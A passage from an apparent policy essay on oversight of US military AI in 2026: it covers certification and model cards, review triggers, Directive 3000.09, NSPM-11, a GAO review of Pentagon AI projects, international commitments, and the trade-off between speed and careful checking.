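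Early trials with users can catch confusing screens while they are still easy to change, as Ding's theory suggests. In September 2026, Hegseth ordered a new office for unmanned systems to try out a purchasing process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The process is still only planned, and its emphasis on rapid testing and fielding may leave little time to act on operators' complaints. The main drawback of such trials is that they take soldiers away from their units. Borrowing 20 operators for one week in four is equivalent to losing five full-time people.

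Certification addresses faults that users can't see on a screen. ARI wants suppliers to show, before the Pentagon awards a contract, that their AI systems meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Each system would have a standard "model card" describing its tests, representative training data, known failures and suitable uses. ARI argues that buyers should examine a system's design before it enters service, because the design largely determines how well people can oversee it. If the card showed that a detector's training images came from Houston, a commander in Germany would have good reason to test it locally before using it.

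In 2003, Patriot crews could have learned from such a card about the misclassifications that testers had already seen, but the Army would still have had to change its training.

Explainability may be the hardest standard to write. Hardly any modern model could meet a standard that required a full account of how a neural network reached each answer, but nearly every language model could meet one that required only a plausible sentence.

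A certificate also covers only the version the supplier submitted. If each of the Pentagon's eight suppliers released a new model every two months, testers would have to certify 48 versions a year, nearly one a week. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models would leave little time to certify each one.

Assaad and Williams recommend that trained experts review the safety of systems that advise on the use of force, with the power to reject them. To account for later changes, they want experts who approve a system to list the events that would trigger another review. Patriot's move to Saudi Arabia before the failure at Dhahran should have been such an event.

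They also recommend that reviewers consider security, trust and legal liability as well as technical faults. Organisations should document what the software does and what people remain responsible for, and train staff accordingly. Governments should consider an independent regulator to ensure the reviews happen, perhaps modelled on nuclear regulation.

Nuclear regulation is an imperfect model. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, and their designs change slowly, whereas the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. A military regulator would probably have to focus on the systems whose mistakes could kill people, and its inspectors would need access to secret data. The regulator would also delay some useful weapons.

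Reusing earlier reviews can reduce that delay. Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. It also sets a 10-day target for legal reviews and allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he reissued the guidance in November.

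The exception for material changes resembles Assaad and Williams's triggers, but it depends on someone recognising that a change matters. If a detector moves from a desert base to a snowy one, its accuracy could be very different, but an official might still treat it as the same system with the same use.

### Checking what AI writes

The Pentagon appears to have stricter written rules for AI-generated code than for intelligence reports. Guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers remain accountable for the code, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

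A similar rule for intelligence could require analysts to label text written by AI and link each claim to its evidence. Someone else would then check the evidence before a commander acted on the report. In the Chinese ship case, a label might have prompted officials to look at the evidence much earlier.

Such checks could take up much of the time AI saves. If a headquarters produces 200 reports a day with 20 claims each, and each claim takes three minutes to check, checking them all requires 25 full-time reviewers. Checking only the 10% of reports most likely to lead to the use of force requires two or three. More mistakes would then remain in the other reports, and some might later end up in a report that influences the use of force.

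A second chatbot could do some of this checking more cheaply, but it might misread an ambiguous cargo list in the same way as the first.

### A day without the software

A force can find out how dependent it is on an algorithm by switching it off during exercises, which also lets staff practise the manual method. One such day a month takes about 5% of working time. The studies of pilots and doctors suggest this practice could be worthwhile, but they don't show how often a targeting officer would need it.

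Practice can't make up for a lack of people, so a small cell's exercises should probably focus on choosing the few targets that matter most. The commander would need to tell other units how little support to expect from the cell.

A manual fallback adds complexity too. While the software is off, staff keep their own list of targets, and when it comes back on, someone has to combine the two lists. If that person misses an entry, the software may recommend a building that the force has destroyed, or one that an officer removed from the list because civilians had moved in. Staff therefore need to practice the changeover as well.

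### More alarms to check

Monitoring a system in service can catch failures that testing missed, but staff have to investigate the alarms. If each of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI uses had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 100 days, together they would produce nearly four false alarms a day. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce that number, but staff might then miss a real decline in accuracy.

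The monitors would also add parts, and adding three to a system of 20 raises the number of possible pairs of parts from 190 to 253. People may check less because they expect the monitor to warn them, much as some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Keeping safeguards simple and separate from the system they protect therefore helps, as does telling users what the safeguards don't cover.

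Lessons from one purchase also need to reach the officials making the next one. In a review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that Pentagon policies did not require officials to collect such lessons, including useful contract terms on testing. Collecting them would take some staff time, but it would cost much less than repeating an expensive mistake.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The latest published version appears to be *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect that January. One of its aims is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in these weapons.

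The directive does not ban any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego wrote that the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for approvals and a working group, but no major new restrictions, Breaking Defense reported at the time.

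On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this was the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, though it may have changed its internal procedures.

Annual reviews of the rules could help them keep up with the technology or gradually weaken them. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. NSPM-11 makes reliable and controllable AI one of its four main aims, but Kane and Chaudhry complain that it gives no office responsibility for this aim and directs no funding to it.

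The directive also barely covers dependence on decision-support software like Maven. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole sequence from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The software that feeds a weapon would then get the same scrutiny as the weapon itself, but reviewers would have far more to examine. If they had to approve every change to every data source, useful corrections could be delayed for months.

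### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its "responsible AI" policy. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for this policy, including oversight, verification and monitoring. In 2022 it listed 64 tasks to put them into practice. Oliverio reports that 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

GAO asked officials from ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Officials said the requirements for four projects were not aligned with the tenets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and the other seven said someone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six had identified operational risks and four had not.

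The gaps these answers show may not be rule violations. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a binding instruction. Some projects were also at an early stage, and all ten offices had taken at least one step towards the oversight the tenets call for.

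GAO warns that ten projects can't represent the whole department. Even if it had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. The survey also took place between June and August 2025, so it can't show the effect of Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026. That strategy changed the policy's emphasis by stating that responsible AI should use models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military uses.

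Staffing is a clearer problem. In February 2026, the division that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. A council for sharing advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four offices told GAO that more collaboration might have eased problems they faced in that time. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Filling the seven empty posts would cost very little compared with Maven or the F-35.

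### International promises

Governments have made similar commitments to one another. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. They agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. They also agree to test systems for well-defined uses throughout their service lives, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections.

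Government experts have also discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2023 they agreed that states should, when necessary, limit these weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their use, and train their operators. Each government has wide discretion over when these measures are necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums still have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so two governments could accept the same limit and apply it to different weapons.

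### Does restraint help the enemy?

The main objection to all these remedies is that an enemy may not adopt them. Hegseth thinks delay is the greater danger, and even ARI, which wants more restrictions, accepts that the side that decides faster has an advantage. A force that waits for certificates could face an opponent that already has better software and more experience using it.

Supporters of safeguards reply that unreliable software is a military weakness. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". ARI adds that enemies can exploit a force's reliance on its software by corrupting data or staging behaviour that misleads the model. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing a model into service can be self-defeating, because soldiers learn to distrust software whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around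 it.

Which side is right depends partly on what is scarce. Suppose a hasty force strikes 1,000 targets a day and chooses correctly 80% of the time, while a careful force strikes 800 and chooses correctly 95% of the time. The hasty force hits 800 real targets a day and the careful one 760, so the hasty force hits 40 more but makes 160 more mistakes. But if each force has 8,000 missiles and uses one per target, the hasty force will run out after eight days, having hit 6,400 real targets, while the careful force will last ten days and hit 7,600.

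A hasty force would have the advantage over a careful one in a war decided on the first day. Haste also helps a missile battery that has seconds to fire. In a longer campaign against buildings, careful checking could strengthen a force as well as protect civilians.

The reply is weaker when a safeguard restricts a weapon that already works well. A drone that accurately recognises tanks but needs permission to attack them cannot attack once the enemy jams its link. A government might still decide that the restriction is worth losing this military advantage, especially where civilians live nearby.
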